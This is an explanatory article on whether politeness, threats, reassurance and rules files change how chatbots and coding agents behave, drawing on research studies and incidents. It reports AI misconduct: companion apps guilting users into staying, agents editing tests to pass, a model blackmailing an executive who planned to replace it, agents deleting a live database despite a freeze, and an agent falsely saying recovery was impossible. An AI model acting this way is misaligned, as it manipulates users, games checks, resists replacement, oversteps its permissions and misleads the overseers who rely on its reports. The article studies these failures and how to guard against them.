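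Chatbots can make it harder for users to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot replied with a tactic that could keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed largely out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

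A user can close the app without the chatbot's agreement, which is more reliable than trying to end the conversation on good terms. If the chatbot is sending unwanted sexual messages, closing the app ends that exchange but may not prevent another, since many companions keep a memory of earlier conversations.

### Bing Chat and the limit on conversation length

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, talked for about two hours with a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney and said that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose described the experience in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, published by The New York Times.

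Roose tried two common tactics. He first objected that he was happily married, and the chatbot insisted that he was not. He then changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him sensible advice but soon returned to its declarations of love. Changing the subject had not removed the long emotional exchange from the conversation.

He had also helped steer the conversation there by asking the chatbot about its hidden desires, so his experience was not typical. But other testers had reported strange or hostile replies too, and Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or take on a tone the company had not intended.

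On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and an answer, and users to 50 turns a day. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation. The limit worked even for people who didn't know that a fresh start might help, but it also interrupted conversations that were going well. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns, which is plausible for web searches but less so for tasks like editing an essay.

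The limit prevented two-hour conversations like Roose's, but not bad answers in the first five turns. It is hard to tell how much it improved the chatbot's behavior, because Microsoft was changing the system in other ways at the same time. Many users complained, and four days later the company raised the limit to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. By June it allowed 30 turns per conversation.

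## Does calming, rewarding or threatening an AI change what it does?

In recent tests, polite, rude, emotional and threatening wording mostly changed AI models' accuracy by a few percentage points or less, and no tone helped every model. Reassurance can make a distressed-sounding model write more calmly. Researchers have also made a model cheat less by changing its internal activity, but users can't do this, and kind words may not have the same effect.

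### Gemini's loops of self-criticism

In June 2025, a user posted a screenshot in which Google's Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*. PC Gamer describes another coding session in which Gemini wrote that it was about to have a mental breakdown. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and the universe, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

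Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, wrote on 7 August that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Google told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic and that the company had already shipped updates that partly fixed it (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*).

A language model continues the text in front of it, so once a phrase has appeared many times in a row, the most likely continuation may be the same phrase. That would explain the repetition, but not why the text was so self-critical to begin with.

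Some users tried being kind. Particle.news' *Google's Gemini AI Caught in Infinite Self-Criticism Loop* says gentler, encouraging prompts or a fresh session could restore more constructive replies for a while. Particle.news is a news aggregator and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence that the replies improved at all.

It is weaker evidence that kindness was the reason. Any new message might have interrupted the loop, even a rude or unrelated one. Google was also changing the model during those weeks. And people are more likely to post about a pep talk that seemed to work than about one that did nothing.

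Users who say a technique worked may mean that the text sounds calmer, the code is better, or the system feels better. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a model could stop apologizing and still write the same faulty code.

### Politeness, insults and threats on test questions

Experiments on tone usually put a sentence in front of a multiple-choice question and count the correct answers. The result that attracted the most interest came from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). It tested GPT-4o on 50 mathematics, science and history questions, each written in five tones, and ran each version ten times. One of the rude versions opened with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8 percent of the questions correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8 percent when they were very rude.

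Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so the gap amounts to two questions. The difference was statistically significant, but the test compared repeated runs of the same questions. It shows that the gap was steady on those questions, but provides little evidence about whether it would appear on another 50.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, report that the gap nearly disappeared when they repeated the test on the same questions in February 2026. Very polite prompts scored 82.2 percent and very rude ones 82.6. Neutral prompts, which had been in the middle, now did worst. The paper also describes a larger experiment, which used 570 questions across 57 subjects from a standard exam for language models and added flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

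| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered the scores of three of the four models and slightly raised the score of the other. The 11-point drop for GPT-5-nano looks like a good reason not to threaten it. The researchers suggest that the model treats hostile prompts as possible attempts to bypass its safety rules and works on that instead of the question, but they call this kind of explanation speculative.

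The drop disappeared in their next experiment. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same four models with new opening sentences and an instruction to reason step by step before answering. GPT-5-nano scored 86.4 percent with the neutral prompt and 86.9 percent with the threat. No model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points across the seven tones. The researchers changed both the wording and the instructions, so it is unclear which change removed the drop. A large effect from a threat in one setup does not reliably predict a similar effect in another.

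Tone had more effect on the length of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers were about 80 percent longer after the polite opening than after the neutral one, and slightly less accurate. Longer answers cost more for anyone who pays by the word. But some openings also contained instructions. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", which could by itself explain why GPT-4o wrote less.

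Other researchers have found different results. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared friendly, neutral and very rude prompts on three other models. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary, the neutral or friendly prompts generally did better, and rudeness reduced the GPT and Llama models' accuracy on some humanities questions but made little difference to Gemini's.

#### Emotional appeals

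Users also tell models about their own feelings. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short statements of happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six sets, ranging from school arithmetic to medicine and social situations. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The changes were larger and less consistent on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Saying "extremely angry" instead of "angry" made little further difference on the medical questions.

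On the arithmetic problems, adding an emotional sentence before, within or after the problem never changed accuracy by more than 1.8 points across four models. Rewording the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. So when a frustrated user complains about the last answer and rewrites a clear question, the rewriting may do more harm than the complaint.

These experiments used single questions with known answers, and mostly small or older models. Tone could matter more in long conversations or in writing tasks, which have no answer key. But people often recommend these tricks as ways to get more accurate answers, and the experiments did measure accuracy.

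### Why a useless trick can seem to work

A trick can have large effects on individual questions and no effect on average. Suppose a model has the following chances of answering five questions correctly:

| Question | Plain prompt | With a threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| B | 70% | 20% | −50 |
| C | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| D | 90% | 60% | −30 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 66% | 66% | 0 |

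Someone who only asks question A, where threats help, will correctly conclude that threats work for that question. If they recommend threats to a friend who asks question B, the friend will get worse answers. Neither can tell from their own results how threats affect answers on average.

In Dobariya and Kumar's larger experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 points across seven tones, but it varied by 18 to 23 points in the most sensitive subjects, including law and formal logic. Each subject had only ten questions, so a 20-point swing is a difference of two answers and could be noise. Zhao and colleagues offer better evidence that the differences between questions are not all noise. They trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and its choices improved results more reliably than using any one emotion throughout. Without such a program, a person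 typing a question would have to guess which emotion to use.

Timing creates belief in tricks too, because people tend to try them after a failure. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question that a model gets right 60 percent of the time. About 400 get a wrong answer. If they all start a new chat and add a threat that does nothing, about 240 of them will now get the right answer:

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 240

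Those 240 people have each seen a failure, a threat and a success, in that order. They would have to compare this with asking again without a threat to find out whether the threat mattered.

Asking again in the same chat can also change the answer. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven recent models a questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They used the answers to calculate a discount rate, which is higher when the choices are more impatient. Telling the models to imagine they were under pressure raised the rate by a factor of 2.8 in a new conversation, and by a factor of 12.6 when the models had already answered once in the same conversation. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A user who angrily repeats a question may therefore get a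 new answer mainly because of the repetition rather than the anger.

### Threats and promises when an agent can cheat

With agents, a dishonest shortcut is often more worrying than a wrong answer. Ozer and Nti tested for such shortcuts with 20 small programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because one of the five tests in each task contradicted its written specification. An agent could follow the specification and report the failed test, or cheat by editing the test or writing code to satisfy it.

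Five models attempted every task under several conditions, for a total of 600 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent.

Threatening these three models with shutdown made no difference. They cheated in 67 percent of episodes with the threat and 68 percent without it. They cheated in 86 percent when the prompt instead described repeated failure and criticism. That suggests that berating an agent can backfire, but the comparison was exploratory. The preregistered analysis combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses.

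Telling an agent that someone is watching, a milder form of pressure, made some models cheat less, but even those still cheated often. A note saying that a human auditor would review every file change reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 97 to 75 percent of episodes, but had no clear effect on Qwen or DeepSeek. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 episodes without the note and 26 of 60 with it.

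Plain guidance worked much better than any of this. In a further 280 episodes, the researchers told agents that the specification took priority, and that they should leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. No agent cheated, including in the 200 episodes with models that had cheated before. Unlike the threats, which only raised the stakes, the guidance gave agents a way to handle the contradiction.

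*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested promises as well as threats. Five models played three puzzle games that they could win by finding a hidden solution or exploiting a bug. Some prompts only told the model to win, some promised a reward for winning and threatened punishment for losing, and others said the model would be replaced if it lost. The models broke the rules about equally often with all three kinds of prompt. The experiment did not separate reward from punishment, so it does not directly test the popular trick of offering a chatbot a tip.

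Rules against cheating also had less effect in these games than the researchers expected, which seems at odds with the success of Ozer and Nti's guidance. The guidance may have worked better because it gave agents an acceptable way to finish without passing every test, while players told to win a game had no such option. The tasks and models also differed.

### Reassuring a model that sounds distressed

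The trouble in the Gemini loops showed in the text itself, and reassurance does have some effect on text. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied how nine models responded to repeated rejection on tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles. After each attempt, a simulated user wrote something like "No, that's not right. Try again." Another language model then scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 10 was an incoherent breakdown. The study collected 4,000 replies per model.

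Only Gemini and Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, regularly produced distressed text. In conversations with eight attempts, the largest Gemma model's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first attempt to 5.5 on the last. More than 70 percent of these conversations reached a score of 5 or more, which the researchers defined as high frustration. For models from other companies, less than 1 percent did.

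The researchers then reassured Gemma before the puzzle, telling it that it was naturally calm and did not take difficult puzzles personally. After each rejection, they added a line such as "Stay positive". In conversations with three attempts, this reduced the average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of replies still scored 5 or more.

This is the best evidence here for the users who encouraged Gemini, but it doesn't show that encouragement works as they hoped. The reassurance was there from the start, so the experiment tested whether it prevents a spiral, while users usually offer it after one has begun. The researchers also measured how frustrated the replies sounded, not whether reassurance improved the work. The puzzles had no correct answers, so reassurance could hardly have helped the model solve them.

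Besides comforting the model, the wording gave it another acceptable result, as Ozer and Nti's guidance does. One of the added lines said that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible were "both wins". Testing comfort and permission to stop separately would show which made the difference.

Retraining was far more effective. The researchers trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with one calm and one frustrated reply to the same puzzle, to prefer the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent across all their tests, including ones with no puzzles. Gemma's scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall.

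But the retrained model was still poor at recovering. When the researchers gave it the start of an extremely frustrated reply to continue, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly frustrated. None of the models they tested this way recovered consistently. This is another reason to open a new chat instead of trying to calm the model.

In the study, Gemma produced about as much distressed text as two rival models before the stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. That stage made Gemma produce more of it and the others less. Gemini may have acquired its self-criticism in a similar way, which would add to Google's explanation of the Gemini loops. Outsiders can't check, because Google does not publish the versions of Gemini from before that stage.

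### How researchers change "calm" inside a model

Words influence a model indirectly, but researchers with access to its internals can change them directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that go with particular emotions. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. They then recorded the activations as the model processed the stories and calculated averages:

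calm direction = average activations for calm stories − average activations for all emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as characters and a plot. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result is called a direction because it gives the proportions in which to raise some numbers and lower others to make the activations more like those for calm stories.

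The researchers checked that the directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, activity rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction.

To test whether a direction affects behavior, researchers add it to the activations while the model is working, which is called steering:

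new activations = old activations + strength × typical size of activations × direction

A strength of 0.05 therefore shifts the activations by about 5 percent of their typical size. A negative strength shifts them the opposite way.

The team tried this on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, much like Ozer and Nti's. The approximate rates of cheating were:

| Direction | Steered away from it | Steered towards it |
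|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% |

Steering also affected how the model behaved in a scenario where it acted as a company's email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials without steering. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering towards "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero.

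These effects are much larger than any that tone of voice had on test questions. A calm-sounding reply is also poor evidence of good behavior. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", it cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they steered it towards "desperate", it could cheat just as often while its reasoning read as composed and methodical.

Steering the model towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made it more likely to agree with users when it should have objected. Steering it away from these states made it harsher.

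#### Could a user's words have the same effect?

Calming, rewarding or threatening messages could have some effect, since the Tylenol example shows that ordinary text changes activity along these directions. In one programming task, activity along the "desperate" direction rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once its cheating solution passed the tests. Ozer and Nti saw more cheating after repeated criticism, which would be consistent with this, but they used other models and did not measure their internal activity.

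But these steering results don't show that telling a model to "take a deep breath" prevents cheating. Researchers choose the strength when they steer, while a user can't tell how far a sentence moves the activations, or whether it moves them the intended way. The emotion directions also respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, which may be the user's or a fictional character's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model's activity that a kind message could improve, although the model can still draw on earlier parts of the conversation.

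Reassurance also leaves the cause of the pressure in place. If an agent has failed an impossible test four times, a reassuring message adds one line to a context window that still contains the test and the four failures. Changing the requirement, or telling the agent it may report that the test is impossible, deals with the cause. Neither this study nor Soligo and colleagues' tested whether reassurance from a user reduces cheating, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

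### Does the model feel anything?

None of these results settles whether a model has subjective experience. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behavior that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on the directions they found. They say this does not imply that the model has any subjective experience. Soligo and colleagues say that distressed text could reflect coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from how people express frustration.

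*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's findings with research on emotion in biological systems and finds only partial support for the comparison with human emotion. The directions in Claude are consistent and distinct, while the brain activity that goes with a human emotion varies considerably. The paper also argues that these directions change the model's output without the wider changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals.

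Developers could train a model to sound calm without changing whatever produces the distressed text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same research, warns that suppressing emotional expression could teach a model to mask its internal state. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in Gemma and found that internal signs of negative emotion had fallen along with the visible ones. They caution that more capable models might be better at hiding such signs.

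It is reasonable for users to be polite out of habit, or in case politeness matters to the model. But a calmer reply does not show that the model felt worse before or feels better now.

### How prompt tricks age

Advice about tone often keeps circulating after the models it was based on have been replaced. In 2023, researchers reported that adding "This is very important to my career" to a request could improve a model's answers. Three years later, Zhao and colleagues found that fixed emotional statements did not reliably improve the performance of the newer models they tested. This contrast is a good reason to retest the original trick before relying on it, though it does not prove that the trick stopped working, because the two sets of experiments used different wording and tasks.

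Advice about rudeness has changed direction more than once. According to Dobariya and Kumar, a study by Yin and colleagues (2024) found that very rude prompts made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 less accurate. GPT-4 scored almost the same with the rudest prompt (76.5 percent) as with the politest (75.8 percent). In 2025, rudeness appeared to help GPT-4o, but by February 2026 that advantage had nearly vanished, even though the questions were the same and the model was nominally the same. OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime, or the first result may have been partly due to chance.

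Users have also long favored capital letters and urgent wording. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested a line beginning "IMPORTANT: THINK CAREFULLY" on a set of tweets and a set of complaints. The plausible range for its effect on accuracy ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.5, and polite openings did no better. An instruction about how to handle uncertainty lowered accuracy on a reading test from 92.3 to 89.3 percent. The content of an instruction can matter more than its urgency, and even one that sounds sensible can lower accuracy.

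Developers can also make a trick unnecessary by fixing the fault it addresses. Reassurance halved Gemma's average frustration score, but retraining the model on 280 pairs of replies removed almost all the frustration. Someone who learned to comfort the old model might keep comforting the new one and wrongly credit their reassurance for its calmer replies.

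## Do rules written in advance hold an agent back?

Written rules change what agents do, but not reliably enough to protect anything the user can't risk losing. Researchers checked 2,053 such rules against real programming work and found that just over half were always followed and more than a third never were. Limits that software enforces are more reliable if they cover the right action, and a backup still helps when both the rules and the limits fail.

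### What people do before a run

The simplest precaution is a sentence in the request, like the one Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost during compaction. Many programmers instead keep a rules file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public code projects had one when Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) wrote *Evaluating AGENTS.md*.

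People also ask for a plan, restrict what the agent can access, back up their work or check the changes afterwards. Some products now have planning and backups built in, but users can arrange all of these themselves.

| Precaution | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for approval | "Ask before you change anything" | The model's output following the text |
| Keeping a rules file | "Never edit the billing folder" | The model's output following the text |
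| Demanding a plan | "List your steps and wait for my answer" | The model keeping to the plan, and the user spotting a bad step |
| Limiting access | Giving the agent a read-only database password | Software that refuses other requests |
| Saving a copy | Copying a folder to a disk the agent can't reach | A copy that is recent and intact |
| Checking changes | Reading every line the agent altered | The user noticing the mistake in time |

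### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. His directions also included "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

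The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin nearly missed this designed control because he believed the agent. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent.

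The freeze seems to have existed only as words in the conversation. After Lemkin got his data back, he tried again to freeze the code, and the agent broke the freeze almost at once. He wrote, "There is no way to enforce a code freeze".

The agent said it had "panicked", but this explains very little. A model asked to account for a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that his agent had listed the safety rules it had violated, so a model's ability to recite a rule afterwards doesn't necessarily mean it followed the rule.

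Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback system. Replit was also working on a planning-only mode. Separate databases would have helped Lemkin most, because an agent that ignores a freeze can then wreck only the development copy.

### A rule the model reads and a limit that software enforces

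A rule in a file is only text in the model's context window. Nothing checks the model's output against the rule before the software acts on that output.

An enforced limit applies after the model makes a request. The software that carries out the requests can check each one against a list of prohibitions and refuse any that are prohibited, however the model words its reasons.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide to the software around a model, recommends checking prohibitions first and letting no later approval overturn them. Permissions in a project's own files should count only after the user has chosen to trust that project, because otherwise a stranger's file could give the agent new powers. The code that enforces these rules can also have bugs, and according to the guide, its own software doesn't yet check every prohibition first.

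In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated online service. Three agents worked on tasks that offered a forbidden shortcut, such as using an unauthorized credential. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 task steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. With no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs.

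The study can't show how well the rules file would have worked alone, because a mistake in Dhuri's script meant that agents with the file always had the gate in front of the online service as well. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found, while the token never reached the service in the five runs with the file. The file may have caused this difference, but five runs are too few to tell.

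When limits fail, it is usually because they leave something out. The PocketOS agent got past the limits of its credentials by using a token it found in an unrelated file. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

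Agents also make some mistakes inside the permitted area. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested agents for actions that went beyond their tasks. Depending on the agent and the type of task, they changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of file-management cases and made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59.33 percent of coding cases. Locking the other files would prevent changes to unrelated files, but not bad edits to a file that the agent needs to edit.

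### "Do not delete anything" in three forms

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of 5,000 client documents without deleting anything. The agent mistakes 300 signed contracts for duplicates of the unsigned drafts and tries to remove them.

| Form of the wish | What happens to the contracts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence: "Do not delete anything" | They survive only if the model's output follows the sentence | Compaction drops the sentence, or the model treats removing duplicates as tidying |
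| A permission: the agent's account can't delete files | The operating system refuses, and the contracts stay where they are | The agent overwrites a contract with a draft, which is not a deletion |
| A backup: last night's copy, on a disk the agent can't reach | The agent deletes them, and the user restores them | The copy lacks today's changes, or nobody notices until a newer backup has replaced it |

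Each form reduces a different part of the expected loss:

files lost = attempts × share of attempts that succeed × files lost for good per success

Suppose an agent with no precautions would make this mistake 20 times in 1,000 such runs and lose 300 files each time, or 6,000 in total. If the sentence prevents 12 of those attempts, the loss falls to 2,400 files. If the permission then stops nine in ten of the remaining attempts, the loss falls to 240. If the backup restores all but five of the 300 files each time, it falls to four.

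These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the precautions fail independently. At PocketOS they didn't, and the company lost its backups along with the database. A backup needs to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work.

### Do agents follow their rules files?

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues compared rules files from public projects with the changes that agents later made. They had a language model write a small program to check each rule, then ran the programs on the agents' saved changes, known as commits. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8 percent of the commits it applied to.

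Agents followed 54.4 percent of the rules behind that average in every commit checked, 37.3 percent in none, and 8.3 percent in only some. Half of the rules applied to three commits or fewer, so the evidence for any one rule was often thin. But among rules that applied to at least five commits, agents still followed 86.2 percent either every time or never. If an agent has ignored a rule several times, rewriting it or enforcing it another way is probably more useful than repeating it.

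The percentages are rough, because only 67 of the 94 checking programs that one of the researchers inspected tested their rule correctly. The study also didn't include agents without a rules file for comparison, so the agents may have done some of what the rules required anyway. And the method only covers rules that leave a trace in the finished files, which a rule like "Ask me before you delete anything" usually doesn't.

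A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that the files have an effect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a configuration file to tell Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with a particular comment. Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance was due to the file.

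People often advise keeping these files short and putting important rules at the top or bottom. In McMillan's 1,650 sessions, neither made a detectable difference for files of 25 to 500 lines. What did matter was how much the agent had already written. With each further function, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 percent. If an agent started at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, and the decline were steady, then ten functions later the odds would be:

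9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.1, or about 84 percent

The decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. The pattern is still a reason to split long jobs into shorter sessions.

#### Rules that ask an agent to hold back

A rule that asks an agent to put a comment at the top of a function is easy to follow because it only adds a step. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, found that it is much harder to get agents to follow rules that require restraint. They gave four agents issues to fix in open-source projects. Some of the projects required contributors to disclose the use of AI, and others banned AI contributions.

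When the researchers copied the disclosure rule into a file that the agents loaded automatically, three of the four agents complied in 60 to 77 percent of runs. When they copied in the ban, three agents never declined the work and the fourth declined in 10 percent of runs. No agent withdrew its contribution more than 23 percent of the time, even after being told which rule it had broken and asked to withdraw.

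Some projects reserved a step for a human, which is close to an "ask before acting" rule. No agent left that step to a human unprompted, though each had only nine or ten chances. The comparison with a user's own rules is imperfect, because here the project's rule conflicted with the user's wish to have the issue fixed. A user who writes "ask me first" creates less of a conflict, but the agent still has a task to finish, which is a reason to carry on without asking.

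### Do rules files improve the work?

An agent can follow its rules without doing better at the task. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones. The new tasks came from projects whose developers had written rules files, so the researchers could compare how the agents did with those files, with AI-written files and with no file.

AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the established tasks and 2 percent on the new ones. Developers' own files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. The files did make the agents do more work, as these averages per task for the developers' files show:

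| Model | Steps without file | Steps with file | Cost without file | Cost with file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.3 | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 | $0.38 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 | 46.6 | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.5 | 32.8 | $0.13 | $0.15 |

Agents generally followed the instruction files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of improvement. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost money without solving many more tasks. Instruction files often described how the project was organized, but these descriptions didn't help agents find the right files sooner.

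The evidence is mixed on whether rules files make agents use more time and text. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which projects with a rules file had 28.6 percent shorter running times and used 16.6 percent less text. A file that saves an agent from searching for the right command could plausibly save more time and text than it adds, but a file full of general advice probably won't.

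Rules can also do harm when they conflict. Dhuri's file had one rule to do exactly what the task specified and another to add idempotency keys, labels that let a service recognize repeated requests and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The tasks didn't specify these keys. Three agents left them out, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex added them as a requirement, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

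Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict, and the 11 steps came from only four small projects, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about rules files in general. But anyone who adds a new rule after every mishap will eventually write two that conflict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping each standing file only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and suggests that narrow rules may be useful for preventing a known failure.

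### What users change after an agent fails them

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied which precautions people take. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. Using a language model, they found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect or want. They sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 types.

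The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent, was that an agent kept running without getting anywhere. In 13.0 percent of complaints, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5 percent it departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. In another 4.2 percent, it took a consequential step without asking. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. The share about ignored instructions and plans fell from about 31 to 21 percent over the period, which could mean that agents improved or that other complaints grew faster.

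The researchers then surveyed 73 people who used agents regularly, nearly half of them software engineers. Each read short scenarios, based on the Reddit posts, that illustrated five types of failure. For each type, they said whether they had experienced it, what they would do immediately and what they would change in the longer term. Of the 365 responses, 187 were about failures people had experienced, 114 about failures they found plausible and 64 about failures they found implausible.

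The scenarios were useful because people remember these events poorly. Before reading any, only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure from their own experience.

Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common longer-term remedy was changing the instructions (36 percent). Others changed the agent's permissions or checked its work by hand. People tended to propose permission changes when an agent had overstepped its authority, and manual checks when it had misreported its work. One participant had started stating the limits of each task explicitly and made it a habit to "always review diffs before committing" (a diff lists the lines that have changed).

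People who had only imagined a failure leaned towards permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards instructions and manual checking. Mittal and colleagues interpret this as pragmatism, since experienced users already have remedies they know how to apply. But the survey only recorded what people said they would do, not whether it worked.

### Why might experience lead to the weaker remedy?

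The two groups were partly answering about different failures. Flattery and excessive agreement were among the failures participants had experienced most, and restricting an agent's permissions can't prevent them. Few participants had seen an agent bypass security or expose private information, where restricting access is the obvious remedy. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the type of failure rather than from experience itself.

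Convenience probably matters too. Adding a sentence takes seconds. A permission takes longer to set up and can interrupt every later run, including the many that would have gone well. Participants also rated failures they had experienced as less serious than ones they had only imagined, and were more willing to delegate again. If the last mishap wasted ten minutes, a sentence may be a proportionate response. The survey may exaggerate this tolerance because it sampled frequent users, which would exclude someone who lost a database and gave up on agents.

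Instructions can also seem more effective than they are, because most runs go well anyway. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 2 percent of runs, and the user adds a rule that has no effect. The chance that the next 30 runs go smoothly is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55 percent

More than half of such users would see no trouble in a month of daily runs and could reasonably conclude that the rule had worked. This hardly matters if the mistake would waste ten minutes, but a lucky month is poor evidence that a rule will stop an agent from deleting a company's data. It makes sense to choose the remedy by how bad the failure could be rather than how bad the last one was.

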